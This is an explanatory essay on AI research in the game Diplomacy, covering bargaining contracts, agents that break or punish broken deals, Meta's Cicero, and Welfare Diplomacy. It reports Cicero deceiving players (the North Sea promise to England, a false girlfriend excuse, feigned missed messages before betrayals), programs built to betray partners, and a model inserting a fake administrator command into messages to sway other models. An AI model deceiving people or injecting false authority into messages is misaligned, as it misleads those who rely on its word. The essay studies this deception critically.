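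3. It estimates what each contract would be worth to both countries, averaging over likely actions by the other five.
4. It estimates what both would get with no deal between them.
5. It offers the contract with the highest Nash bargaining score.

In the first step, the program ranks actions by their value to Italy plus a fraction of their value to Austria. It rescales Austria's value so that the weaker country's gains still count. If Italy expects a score of 0.30 and Austria 0.10, the program triples Austria's value before applying the fraction.

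The Nash bargaining score, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the two players' gains over having no deal. If a contract gives them $d_1$ and $d_2$, and no deal gives them $d_1^0$ and $d_2^0$, the score is

$$(d_1 - d_1^0)(d_2 - d_2^0)$$

A contract's score is the product of the two players' gains over no deal, or zero if either player would be worse off. A contract that gives both players a gain of 2 scores 4, while one that gives them gains of 3.5 and 0.5 scores 1.75, even though the total gain is the same. If the players can also agree to choose between contracts at random, maximising this score is the only rule that meets a set of fairness conditions, such as never picking a contract when another would be better for both players and treating players in identical positions the same way.

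The fourth step is difficult because the players' alternatives depend on one another. If Austria turns Italy down, it may be able to deal with France instead, which would make "no deal" with Italy worth more to Austria than acting alone. But what France would offer depends on France's own alternatives. The program therefore starts by assuming that nobody makes a deal, works out the best contract for every pair, updates each player's alternatives and repeats. It changes the estimates gradually, because otherwise the predicted partnerships could keep switching back and forth.

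### Whose plan?

In the matching game, a contract can give both orders at once: Austria attacks Munich and Italy supports, or the reverse. If both players randomise without a deal, each can expect 0.75, so the contract in which Austria attacks scores

$$(3 - 0.75)(1 - 0.75) = 0.5625$$

The contract in which Italy attacks has the same score. If the players could agree to flip a coin between the two contracts, each would expect 2, and the score would be $(2-0.75)^2 = 1.5625$. But contracts in this protocol specify definite orders, so they can't include a coin flip. The program's estimate of the no-deal outcome may also be lower than 0.75. It has each country take the action that looks best for itself, and if each thinks the other will attack with probability below three quarters, both attack and get nothing. The two contracts then score 3 each, so they still tie, and a coin flip would score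 4.

The players therefore still have to settle whose plan to follow. Suppose each offers the contract in which it attacks, and each must choose one of the two. If they choose different contracts, they have no deal and go back to randomising. In equilibrium, each chooses its own contract 90% of the time and expects 0.975, as in one round of simultaneous talk in Farrell's model. Contracts that spell out every order and bind both players do no better here than non-binding talk, because the difficulty is agreeing on one.

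Kramár and colleagues added a rule to deal with this. A player who chooses one of the two contracts can also indicate that the other would be acceptable. If both players do this but choose different contracts, the software picks one at random. This gives Austria and Italy the shared coin flip they needed and raises each player's expected payoff to 2.

It works because the negotiators run the same program and report honestly which deals they would accept. A player could do better by pretending that only its own plan was acceptable. If a flexible player accepts whatever plan an inflexible partner insists on, the payoffs are as follows, with Austria's first:

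| | Italy accepts either plan | Italy insists on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Austria accepts either plan | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Austria insists on its own | 3, 1 | 0.75, 0.75 |

This is a game of Chicken in which insisting corresponds to refusing to swerve. When both players randomise in equilibrium, each insists 80% of the time and has an expected payoff of 1.2, which is better than without the rule but well short of 2. Kramár and colleagues didn't test negotiators that exploit the rule in this way.

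Exact ties will be rare in real positions, and an alternative partner can break one. Suppose France offers Austria a separate deal worth 1.2. Supporting an Italian attack is worth only 1 to Austria, so it is now worse for Austria than having no deal with Italy. That leaves the contract in which Austria attacks, which still scores $(3-1.2)(1-0.75) = 0.45$. But the players have to agree on what the alternatives are worth. Each program estimates this from its own random draws, so Italy may underestimate France's offer to Austria.

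### How much contracts helped

To measure the effect of negotiation, Kramár and colleagues had negotiators play against silent programs that used the same networks and the same way of choosing moves. They ran 10,000 games for each mix of the two. With binding contracts, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent players under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since each had more potential partners.

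If the largest of these ratios comes from games with six negotiators and one silent player, and the seven players' shares of the wins add up to 100%, the silent player wins about 6.3% of the time and each negotiator about 15.6%, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. Each negotiator therefore gains a little, and the silent player loses more than half of an equal share. If all seven players negotiated equally well, none could gain on average.

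The gap between the protocols is consistent with matching orders being worth much more than making peace, but it doesn't establish this, because the experiment changed several things at once. Under Propose-Choose, players made a different type of contract, used a different algorithm and could have only one partner per turn. Negotiators in those games also knew which players were silent and didn't waste their choice on them. Kramár and colleagues point out that Mutual Proposal might do better with a contract other than peace.

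These negotiators were a clear success, though, compared with the contest entrants of 2017 and 2018. The obvious difference is that they used networks trained on human games and self-play to simulate what each agreement would lead to, whereas Agent Madoff's formula doesn't account for what the two players would achieve together.

### Breaking contracts

Promises aren't binding in the official rules, so Kramár and colleagues next let some programs break them. Their Simple Deviator signs contracts and then chooses its orders as if it hadn't signed them. The Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, and breaks its own side if its best action that does so looks even slightly better than its best action that doesn't.

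The Simple Deviator clearly beat honest negotiators, and the Conditional Deviator did better still. At their best, deviators won almost three times as often as players that always kept their word.

This depends on the type of agreement. The orders in the Munich contract, for example, form an equilibrium, so neither player would gain by breaking it alone, and nobody has to enforce it.

Unlike the Munich contract, the truce between Trieste and Venice is one that either side can gain by breaking. Suppose an army earns its owner 1 by going elsewhere, and capturing the other's city gains the attacker 2 and costs the victim 2. If both keep the truce, each gets 1. If only Italy breaks it, Italy gets 2 and Austria ends up with −1. A Conditional Deviator would keep the Munich contract and break the truce.

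Under Propose-Choose, a contract covers all of both players' units, so it can combine a joint attack that is self-enforcing with a withdrawal that isn't. The deviator also knows from the contract where each of its partner's units will be. If a player agrees to move an army from Vienna to Galicia, its partner knows that Vienna will be empty. The deviators' success suggests that such opportunities are common.

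### Punishing deviators

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Binary Negotiators behave honestly, but if a partner breaks a contract with them, they make no more deals with that partner for the rest of the game. Sanctioning Agents go further and try to reduce the deviator's score. If player $j$ has broken a contract with player $i$, then from that point on, player $i$ chooses the action that maximises

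$$V_i(s') - \alpha V_j(s')$$

where $s'$ is the resulting position and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the punishment. They used $\alpha = 1$, so taking a point from the deviator counts as much as gaining one. Suppose Austria has betrayed Italy, and one Italian action leaves Italy with 0.20 and Austria with 0.25, while another leaves Italy with 0.18 and Austria with 0.15. The first scores −0.05 and the second 0.03, so Italy chooses the second, giving up 0.02 to cost Austria 0.10.

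Refusing further deals greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage, and removed it in some mixes of players. Sanctions worked better. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, a deviator won much less often than they did. Both kinds of defender played exactly like ordinary negotiators until someone broke a contract, so they kept the benefits of making deals.

A Conditional Deviator is an easy target for punishment because it breaks contracts early in the game for tiny gains. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator that chooses its moment. It keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one is above one threshold and a measure of how dangerous its partners' retaliation would be is below another. After that it acts like a Conditional Deviator. They tried many pairs of thresholds, each in more than 40,000 games with one Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning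 Agents, and kept the best:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first break | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a break | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a break | 53.1% | 52.6% |

So the best deviator found was almost always honest. A 1.7% advantage means winning about 14.5% of games when each of the others wins about 14.25%. Even that may be partly luck, because with 40,000 games and one winner in each, the ratio would have a standard error of about 1.4%, and the best of many settings tends to look better than it is. The program waits to break a contract until it has a lot to gain and its partners can do little about it, so its high win rate after a break doesn't mean that the break won those games. Human players also often keep their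 promises until a decisive betrayal late in the game.

### Why the punishment may not last

Kramár and colleagues describe a population of Sanctioning Agents as only close to an equilibrium. An agent could gain slightly by breaking one of its own contracts at the right moment. It could also gain by not punishing when many players break contracts, because punishing then considerably hurts its own results.

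The second problem exists because nothing binds players to punish, just as nothing binds them to keep a contract. The threat of punishment discourages Austria from breaking the contract, but once Austria has broken it, giving up 0.02 to hurt Austria can't undo the betrayal, and Italy would do better to look after its own score. A Sanctioning Agent carries out the threat because Kramár and colleagues changed what it maximises. An agent that was free to learn might stop punishing. The other five players also benefit when Italy holds Austria back, but only Italy gives anything up to do it.

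In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a similar threat can keep cooperation fully stable, because there is always likely to be another round in which to punish. A Diplomacy game ends, and by turn 93 of 110 a betrayed player has little time left to retaliate and may have few units to do it with. Bachrach and Kramár suggest having the same players meet in several games, or keeping track of their reputations. Either would again give players a reason not to betray late in a game, but neither is possible in a single anonymous game.

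### How far this answers the 2020 question

If Gray and colleagues meant versions of Diplomacy with a channel for making agreements, the answer to their question is partly yes when that channel is contracts. Agents can use search to find joint plans and benefit from them once each candidate plan contains both partners' orders. But the negotiators search for good deals between pairs of players, rather than computing an equilibrium for all seven as Gray and colleagues did. Without a deal, they choose moves by sampled best response.

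The restriction to pairs matters most when a leader is about to win, the situation in which SearchBot did worst. Holding a line against a power with 16 centres may take matching orders from three or four players. Under Propose-Choose, a player can sign only one contract per turn, so Austria can fix its orders with Italy or with Turkey but not with both. Peace contracts can stop several players from attacking one another, but they don't specify which provinces to defend.

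Because contracts cover a single turn, Austria and Italy can't trade Munich now for Vienna next year. The value function can't make up for this, because it was trained on games without negotiation and Kramár and colleagues didn't retrain it. It estimates the value of a position as if nobody would ever make another deal, so it also leaves out the partners a player loses by breaking a contract.

The negotiators also met only players that were silent or negotiated by the same method, though some who negotiated broke their agreements afterwards. The negotiators shared a protocol that fixed the meaning of every proposal, the same networks for estimating a deal's value, and the same honest way of stating which deals they would accept. Two companies' negotiators could use the same protocol and still disagree about whether a contract was fair, but Kramár and colleagues didn't test that case or try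 their negotiators with people. They note that they hadn't used anything like piKL to keep the programs' play close to human habits, so a person might find even an honest proposal strange.

A contract helps only its two parties predict each other. When a negotiator chooses its orders, it assumes that its partner will keep the contract, but it predicts the other players' orders as if they had made no agreements. If Austria and Italy have agreed to take Munich, Germany's program can therefore underestimate the danger. A network that predicts each player separately has the same problem.

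## Correlated plans: predicting moves arranged in private

In full press, every player is regularly in Germany's position, because any two of the others may have made a private deal. Such a deal makes their orders statistically dependent, so Germany could predict Italy's order much better if it knew Austria's. But the deal needn't change how often either country attacks Munich, so predicting each player separately won't reveal it.

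*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero, Meta's program for full press, handles moves arranged in private, and points out that players outside a deal don't know what Cicero has arranged. If Cicero plays Italy and tells Austria that it is moving to Venice, France can't adjust its orders in response. A single search over all seven players, like SearchBot's, would have France respond to the secret if it used Cicero's conversations. Cicero therefore has to allow for deals it hasn't heard about, without assuming that other players will react to deals kept secret from them.

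### From conversations to orders

Cicero works out its plan again every time it sends or receives a message:

1. It predicts each player's orders from the board, the recent moves and its own conversations, using a language model trained on human games. It keeps 35 candidate actions per player.
2. It runs six two-player searches, one with each other power, to improve these predictions.
3. It combines the six predictions into joint actions and gives more weight to actions that tend to go together.
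4. It chooses the orders that do best against the combined prediction, with a slight preference for orders that fit its conversations.

The language model's predictions aren't safe to use on their own, because a program that simply followed them would let its rivals choose its orders. In one position, the model put the chance of England convoying an army to Norway at 94%. Russia, which much preferred that the army go to Belgium, then sent a message thanking England for agreeing to convoy it there. England had not agreed to this, but the model now put the chance of Belgium at 85%. In human games, people usually send such thanks when there really is a deal, and the model had learned that the two go together but not that the deal causes the thanks.

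The two-player searches correct for this by also accounting for each action's value. They use DiL-piKL, the human-anchored search from Diplodocus. In the search with France, the anchor policies for Cicero and France use only the messages those two have exchanged, so France can't respond to anything Cicero told Austria. The other five players' orders come from a network trained without messages that has learned which orders usually go together.

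At this stage, Cicero judges promises through its search rather than a separate lie detector. If Austria promises to hold but would gain a lot by attacking, the search predicts an attack more often than the promise alone would suggest. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees to leave the English Channel in return for France withdrawing its fleet, Cicero predicts with 85% confidence that England will leave, and it withdraws the fleet. If England also wants French armies to leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero still withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies on the coast, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

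To combine the six predictions, Cicero draws 1,000 joint actions, picking each player's part separately. It then gives each joint action $a$ the weight

$$w(a) = \frac{\pi^{RL}(a)}{\prod_j \pi_j^{RL}(a_j)}$$

where $\pi^{RL}(a)$ is the probability that the network without messages gives to the whole joint action, and $\pi_j^{RL}(a_j)$ is the probability it gives to player $j$'s part alone. A weight above 1 means that these actions occur together more often than they would by chance. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

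Finally, Cicero chooses the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i)$$

where $u_i$ is its expected score against the combined prediction $\pi_{-i}$, and $\tau_i(a_i)$ is the probability of the action according to the language model. The strength $\lambda$ is only 0.003. If the conversations make one action ten times less likely than another, Cicero will still choose it for an extra expected score of $0.003 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.7 percentage points.

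### Defending Munich

Suppose Cicero plays Germany, and its network has learned that Austria's and Italy's orders usually match in this position. The network gives each of the two matched pairs, where both countries attack or neither does, a probability of 0.45, and each of the two mismatched pairs, where only one attacks, 0.05. Each country attacks half the time, so treating them as independent would give every pair 0.25. The weights are $0.45/0.25 = 1.8$ for matched pairs and $0.05/0.25 = 0.2$ for mismatched ones.

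If the two-player searches also predict that each country attacks half the time, the weights raise the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 90%. This can change Germany's best orders. Suppose Germany also has an army in Berlin, which can either support Munich and save it, or go elsewhere for a gain of 3. Losing Munich has a value of −4. With independent predictions, sending the army away is worth $3 - 0.5 \times 4 = 1$ on average, so this looks better than defending. With the weights, it is worth $3 - 0.9 \times 4 = -0.6$, so Germany should defend.

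The predictions from the searches will usually differ from the network's. Suppose that, after talking to both players, Cicero expects Austria to attack with probability 0.7 and Italy with probability 0.4:

| Austria, Italy | Weight | Before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| attack, support | 1.8 | 42% | 71% |
| support, attack | 1.8 | 12% | 20% |
| attack, attack | 0.2 | 28% | 5% |
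| support, support | 0.2 | 18% | 3% |

The weights raise the chance of a match from 54% to 91%. They also change the predictions for each player. Italy's predicted chance of attacking falls to about 26%, because Austria will probably attack and Italy's orders probably fit Austria's.

One weakness of the method is that the weights depend on the board and recent orders but not on messages. If Austria has just complained to Germany that Italy never replies, Cicero may change its prediction for Austria, but the weights stay the same. Another weakness is that weighting only helps with joint actions Cicero has drawn. If a secret plan combines two orders that each look 1% likely, they come up together on average once in 10,000 draws, so there is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 draws contains the plan.

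### Learning the effects of talk without simulating it

Cicero needs a value function and a network that predicts which orders go together, and it learns both through self-play. Having its copies hold full conversations in millions of positions would take far too much computation. Bakhtin and colleagues avoided this by noticing that records of human orders already reflect the effects of talk. If people playing Austria and Italy often agree on an attack, their orders will match more often than chance, and a network can learn this without reading their messages.

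They therefore trained a network to predict all seven players' orders together. Unlike SearchBot's network, it can make its prediction of an Italian support order depend on an Austrian move.

The next step was to improve on human play without losing these links. Ordinary piKL pulls each player toward that player's own habits. CoShar piKL (for "correlated and shared") pulls all of them toward one joint policy. If $\tau(a)$ is the human probability of joint action $a$, each round of the search moves toward

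$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\left(\sum_i \frac{Q_i(a_i)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $Q_i(a_i)$ is player $i$'s expected score from action $a_i$, given what the others tend to do when $i$ chooses it. If the human policy has no correlation, this is the same as ordinary piKL.

Suppose people's orders in the matching game match 90% of the time, as in the Munich example. With a pull of strength 1 on that game's payoff scale, CoShar piKL reaches a joint policy in which the orders match 83% of the time. Ordinary piKL, which uses only the fact that each player attacks half the time, reaches a match rate of 47%. CoShar piKL loses some of the correlation because each player would rather be the attacker, which raises the chance that both attack from 5% to 16%.

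CoShar piKL is too slow to run exactly, because 35 candidate actions for each of seven players make more than 60 billion joint actions. In training, Bakhtin and colleagues used a shortcut called Correlated Best Response. It draws joint actions from separate policies, weights them to restore the correlation found in human play, and trains the network to move slightly toward the result. Repeating this over many games replaces a full search on each turn.

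One test measured how much correlation helps by comparing two networks that imitated people, one predicting each player separately and the other predicting everyone together. Each network scored 13% when it controlled a single player against six imitators. The equal scores were expected, because the two should play the same way when controlling only one player. When each network controlled six players against one program that used search, the six scored 47% in total with separate predictions and 52% with joint ones. The standard errors are 0.9 points, so the gain from matching orders is fairly clear. Self-play raised the total to 54%.

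Planning for deals is a disadvantage when nobody makes them. Against six players that coordinated, a search scored 55% with Cicero's value function and 47% with a value function trained on the assumption that players act independently. But in a population of programs that did act independently, Cicero's value function averaged 22% and the other one averaged 26%.

### Partners who agree before the game

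A network trained on human games can learn how often Austria's and Italy's orders match, but it doesn't explain how the two players get their orders to match. Game theorists study a simpler version of that problem, in which a fixed team faces one opponent. The team members all receive the same payoff, and the opponent loses whatever they gain.

Suppose Germany holds Munich and Vienna. Austria can attack either city, Italy can support either attack, and for now both value any capture equally. Germany can spare a supporting unit for only one city, and even a supported attack fails there. If Austria and Italy always choose Munich, Germany will reinforce it. If each picks a city at random, their choices match half the time, and Germany has reinforced the chosen city in half of those cases. They therefore capture a city 25% of the time, and no other pair of independent policies guarantees them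 more.

Game theorists call this solution a team-maxmin equilibrium. According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), it gives the team the best payoff it can guarantee without coordination, and no other Nash equilibrium is better for the team. But it can be very hard to compute. Even a team of two may need irrational probabilities, according to *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016).

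Now suppose Austria and Italy agree beforehand to flip a coin that Germany can't see, and attack Munich on heads and Vienna on tails. Their orders always match, so they succeed half the time. If a third ally had to choose the same city too, the team would succeed only 12.5% of the time without the coin, but still 50% with it.

The coin is an example of a coordination device. In *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021), the team agrees on a set of joint plans before the game. Just before play, the device draws one of them, and each member carries out their part. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) distinguishes this device from a communication device, which keeps making recommendations during the game.

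The device also removes the problem of incompatible equilibria. Because the members share a payoff, *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) points out, the team counts as a single player. The game then has only two sides with opposite interests, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium each side has found. (In a game with many turns, a joint plan has to cover every situation that might come up, so there can be far too many plans to list.)

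In no-press Diplomacy, players can't meet beforehand or share a secret coin flip. In full press, Austria and Italy can agree on a plan and even flip a coin by exchanging messages, but they still aren't a team in this sense, because they want different things and nothing binds them to a plan, such as a truce, that either could gain by breaking. Germany also has a harder problem than the opponent in a team game, because it has to guess who is on the team.

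### Turning plans into messages

To arrange a joint plan, Cicero has to tell its partner about it. Its dialogue model has 2.7 billion parameters and learned from 40,408 human games with nearly 13 million messages. By default, such a model imitates how people talk, whether or not the words fit Cicero's plans. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained it to write messages that match an "intent", a set of planned actions for the sender and the recipient.

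This meant labelling every human message with the plan behind it. Another model supplied the labels by predicting what the sender and recipient would have done if the conversation had ended with that message. It had learned only from cases in which the players seemed to be telling the truth. The orders that players eventually gave would have been unreliable labels, because players lie and change their minds.

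During a game, Cicero uses its own planned orders as its half of the intent. For the other half, it considers actions that the recipient is likely to take or would benefit from, and picks the one best for Cicero. For example, if Cicero is playing Austria and plans to attack Munich, and Italian support is plausible, it will ask Italy for that support. It then discards messages that look like nonsense, contradict the intent or would lower its expected score. Diplomacy experts judged that, before any filtering, 93% of the messages written with intents fitted Cicero's plan, compared with 83% of those written without them.

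### Results against people

Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league between August and October 2022. Each negotiation lasted five minutes, and the other players didn't know that one of them was a program. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than twice the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so the opponents' average follows from Cicero's. Cicero scored 1.8 times an equal share, which would be 14.3%. It ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, behind a person who averaged 35% over 11 games.

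SearchBot and Diplodocus had scored 26% to 27% against people without saying anything. They played different people under different rules, so we can't conclude that talk added nothing, but the score alone isn't evidence of skilful negotiation.

Counts of support orders are more informative. Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often one power supported another's move and the other power made that move. Cicero gave or received 2.6 of these supports per game, while the human players averaged 3.5. Cicero would have had 2.1 with the orders it had planned before any talk on each turn, and 1.6 with the orders Diplodocus would have chosen. So talking during the turn helped Cicero coordinate with the human players, but it still coordinated less than they did.

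### Tactics or cooperation?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much communication contributed to Cicero's success. They first ran 180 games between seven Ciceros, in which three could send messages and four were silent. The three exchanged full natural language, only messages about game actions, or random messages from old games. Messages about game actions did best, adding about 0.2 supply centres compared with random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

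The interval is wide, so the effect of language may be larger than the comparison with France makes it look. A gain of 0.9 centres would be substantial when the average player has fewer than five. The experiment also measured the effect of the content of messages more than the effect of being able to take part in the conversation. In simulations by Bakhtin and colleagues, a Cicero that sent no messages and ignored those it received averaged 10.5% against six normal Ciceros, nearly four standard errors below an equal share.

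Other simulations by Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that talk can help a player without improving coordination. Against six programs that imitated people, Cicero averaged 32%. When it sent about four times as many messages, it averaged 50%, and it did just as well (52%) when those messages had no link to its plans. The imitators had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies, so the number of messages was enough to win them over. Sending more messages made almost no difference against copies of Cicero.

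Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with two to four people each and Ciceros in the other seats. Cicero won 20 of them, but Ciceros held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had had the same chance. Copies of one program may also coordinate unusually well with each other. Still, the Ciceros averaged more centres than the people did with each of the seven powers, so they were probably much stronger tactically.

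The people wrote down their planned moves before each negotiation, and Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded Cicero's plans as well. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient adopted a move that hadn't been in their original plan:

| Sender | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as persuasive as Cicero with other people. This fits the finding that human players matched more support orders, but a lack of skill may not fully explain it. The participants knew they were playing against a program and became good at spotting it. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people, so some may have ignored good suggestions out of distrust. Cicero also tends to suggest moves it already predicts the recipient will make. A message confirming Italy's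 existing plan to support Austria, for example, can be useful without changing Italy's mind.

Even so, this evidence and the support counts both suggest that Cicero coordinated with people to some extent but won mainly by choosing good orders.

### Was Cicero honest?

In their conclusion, Bakhtin and colleagues say that controlling Cicero's messages through its plans made it "largely honest and helpful". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, reviewed the game transcripts and reached a very different view. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany that they would invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England believed this, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, a human player asked Cicero where it had been during a ten-minute server outage, and it replied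 that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

In December 2022, the Cicero team answered questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official and wrote that the program may change its planned moves but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead" opponents. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero made its promise to England after planning the attack with Germany. When Agence France-Presse asked about the findings, Meta didn't contest them and called Cicero "purely a research project", according to Inquirer's *AI is already deceiving us, experts warn*.

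The order of the messages is strong evidence, but it doesn't rule out a change of mind. The LessWrong post *we need to talk about cicero* points out that Cicero updates its plan after every message, so it could have intended to attack, then to defend, and then to attack again. The post considers this an absurd defence, since a promise that lasts only until the next message is worth very little. Cicero's design makes such reversals easy, because a small gain in expected score is enough for it to abandon what it has said. Simple error is also possible, since the filter for messages that contradicted Cicero's plans caught only about 65% of them. To settle what happened, one would need to see Cicero's plan when it sent each message.

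The two sides also address different questions. The Cicero team described what the program planned when it wrote a message. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs to pursue a goal other than the truth, which doesn't require an intention to lie. Whether or not Cicero intended to lie, England ended up with a false belief and Cicero benefited.

In the games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues, automatic checks flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, and the checks covered specific moves, not promises of alliance or defence like the one to England. The results support the claim that Cicero was usually honest about its immediate orders, but provide little evidence about broken alliances.

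In *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, who worked on Cicero, describes a behaviour of Cicero's that fell between honesty and lying. When Cicero planned to betray a player, it generated truthful messages about the plan, but the filter rejected them all because sending them would hurt Cicero's position, so Cicero stopped writing to that player. On the next turn, it would often apologise and say it hadn't seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra says this worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero didn't try it twice on the same person.

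The apology was false in the same way as the story about the girlfriend. Cicero's safeguards compared its messages with the orders it planned to give. They did nothing to stop false statements about the past or about Cicero itself.

Zijlstra explains that honesty made good strategic sense because players who lie lose the trust of others. But Cicero's search couldn't account for this. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered messages only in terms of players' actions on the current turn, and didn't model how they might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Its value function didn't take messages as input, so it would give a position the same score whether Cicero had reached it by keeping a promise or breaking one, if the board and recent orders were the same.

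More recent programs built on general-purpose language models can keep written records of their relationships with other powers. In the system described in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each agent keeps a private diary and classifies every other power on a scale from enemy to ally. After each round of talks, it writes down which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them. If those notes reflect what determines the agent's orders, they could show whether a broken promise was a lie from the start.

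## Variants and tests that separate coordination from tactical skill

Cicero's results showed that a program can score highly in Diplomacy without coordinating especially well. If a program playing Italy takes Munich, its score goes up by the same amount whether it found an attack that needed no help, Germany carelessly left the city empty, or an Austrian army supported the attack on the right turn.

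### What the available measures show

Researchers often test a program with copies of itself. Under the standard rules, the average score of seven copies is always one seventh, so it is uninformative. The one-against-six score avoids this problem by including an outsider, but the outsider's tactics also affect the result.

In games where everyone can gain, the average score of copies playing each other is informative, though it may not predict how well they do with other partners. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from the prisoner's dilemma. Larger language models always cooperated with their copies, but when one played a model with eight billion parameters, both ended up defecting. The effect was weaker when the models reasoned in writing first. Because the small model defected, the larger one would have scored even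 lower by cooperating, so its low score was due more to its partner than to its own play.

In one Hanabi test, models' scores with copies of themselves were a better guide to how they would score with other partners. Ramesh and colleagues put a single Grok 3 Mini into teams of o4-minis. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two, unlike the self-play agents, whose scores collapsed in cross-play. But the test covered only one pair of models, which may have learned similar habits from similar text.

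A program can't score well with strangers through private habits, but the strangers in these tests are often quite similar to the program. For example, the cross-play test in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) pairs agents that share a training method and architecture but differ in their random seeds. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) says that researchers rarely check whether cross-play rankings hold for people, and describes a planned study that would do so with 100 participants and four types of agent. In Diplomacy, a program may also do badly among strangers because they are better tacticians, so a fair test needs strangers whose tactical skill is about equal to that of the program's copies they replace.

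Effective support orders are a closer measure of coordination in the narrow sense. They made up three times as large a share of supports between powers when people could talk privately. But counting them leaves out truces and attacks that draw away a defender. The count also depends on how often a player needs help. A program that can take Munich alone will receive less support than a weaker one, even if it coordinates just as well.

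Another test is to let players communicate and compare the results with silent play. In the contract experiments that Bachrach and Kramár describe, negotiators won up to two and a half times as often as silent players with the same tactics. Communication clearly made the difference there, but players can use it to mislead as well as to coordinate. In one experiment in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, a model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Inserting a fake administrator's command into its messages improved a power's attitude 31% of the time, compared with 11% for ordinary lies.

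It is hard to separate coordination from tactical skill using records of human games. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label messages from webdiplomacy.net. Players who discussed moves tended to gain more supply centres that year (a correlation of 0.24), but so did players who apologised (0.18) or complimented others (0.15). A player who is doing well may have more allies to write to, so the messages could be a result of success as much as a cause.

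### Welfare Diplomacy

Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, changed the goal of the game so that all the players can gain at once. The map and the orders stay the same, but players may keep fewer units than their centres allow, and they earn points for doing so. If player $i$ has $C_{i,t}$ centres and $U_{i,t}$ units after the winter of year $t$, the player's total over $T$ years is

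$$W_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (C_{i,t} - U_{i,t})$$

The game ends after a fixed number of years. It has no winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

Suppose Austria and Italy have five centres each and keep four units each because they don't trust one another. Each earns 1 point a year. If they cut their forces to one unit each, both earn 4, and nobody else loses anything. But if only Italy disarms, Austria can use its four units to capture two Italian centres and then disband three of them. From then on Austria earns 6 points a year and Italy earns 2.

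Mukobi and colleagues analysed disarmament on a simplified board, where each player starts with one centre and can claim a neutral one next to it. With at least six players, it is an equilibrium for everyone to disband all their units at the end of the same year, as long as the others will seize the centres of anyone who cheats. This fails if they disarm two years before the last year, because a cheat could gain too much before the others can respond. Everyone earns more if they disarm earlier, but then they must be able to rearm and punish a cheat together. If two players border the same neutral centre, there are two efficient equilibria, one for each possible owner, and the players disagree about which is better. Austria and Italy face the same kind of choice at Munich.

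Mukobi and colleagues had each of six language models play five ten-year games against copies of itself, with three rounds of messages per turn. They measured success by the geometric mean of the players' points per year, which is zero if any player earns nothing. The highest possible value is about 4.8, which requires six powers to take five centres each, Italy to take four, and all seven to disband all their units at the end of the first year. GPT-4 did best, and Claude 2.0 also beat players that gave random orders, but many of the others did no better than random. All these models date from 2023 or earlier and are far behind current ones.

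They then replaced one player with an exploiter. It behaved like the GPT-4 agent until the other players had ten or fewer units or three years had passed. Then it switched to FPPI-2, the no-press program trained by Anthony and colleagues, and started conquering its neighbours. Once it had more than ten centres or only two years remained, it disarmed again and collected its points. This single exploiter profited at the others' expense. The language models' outputs continued to attribute peaceful motives to it long after it had begun to attack.

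The victims failed to organise a joint defence, but they also failed to move and support their own units properly, so their losses reflect poor tactics as well as poor coordination. The estimates are also rough, because Mukobi and colleagues ran only one game for each choice of exploiter.

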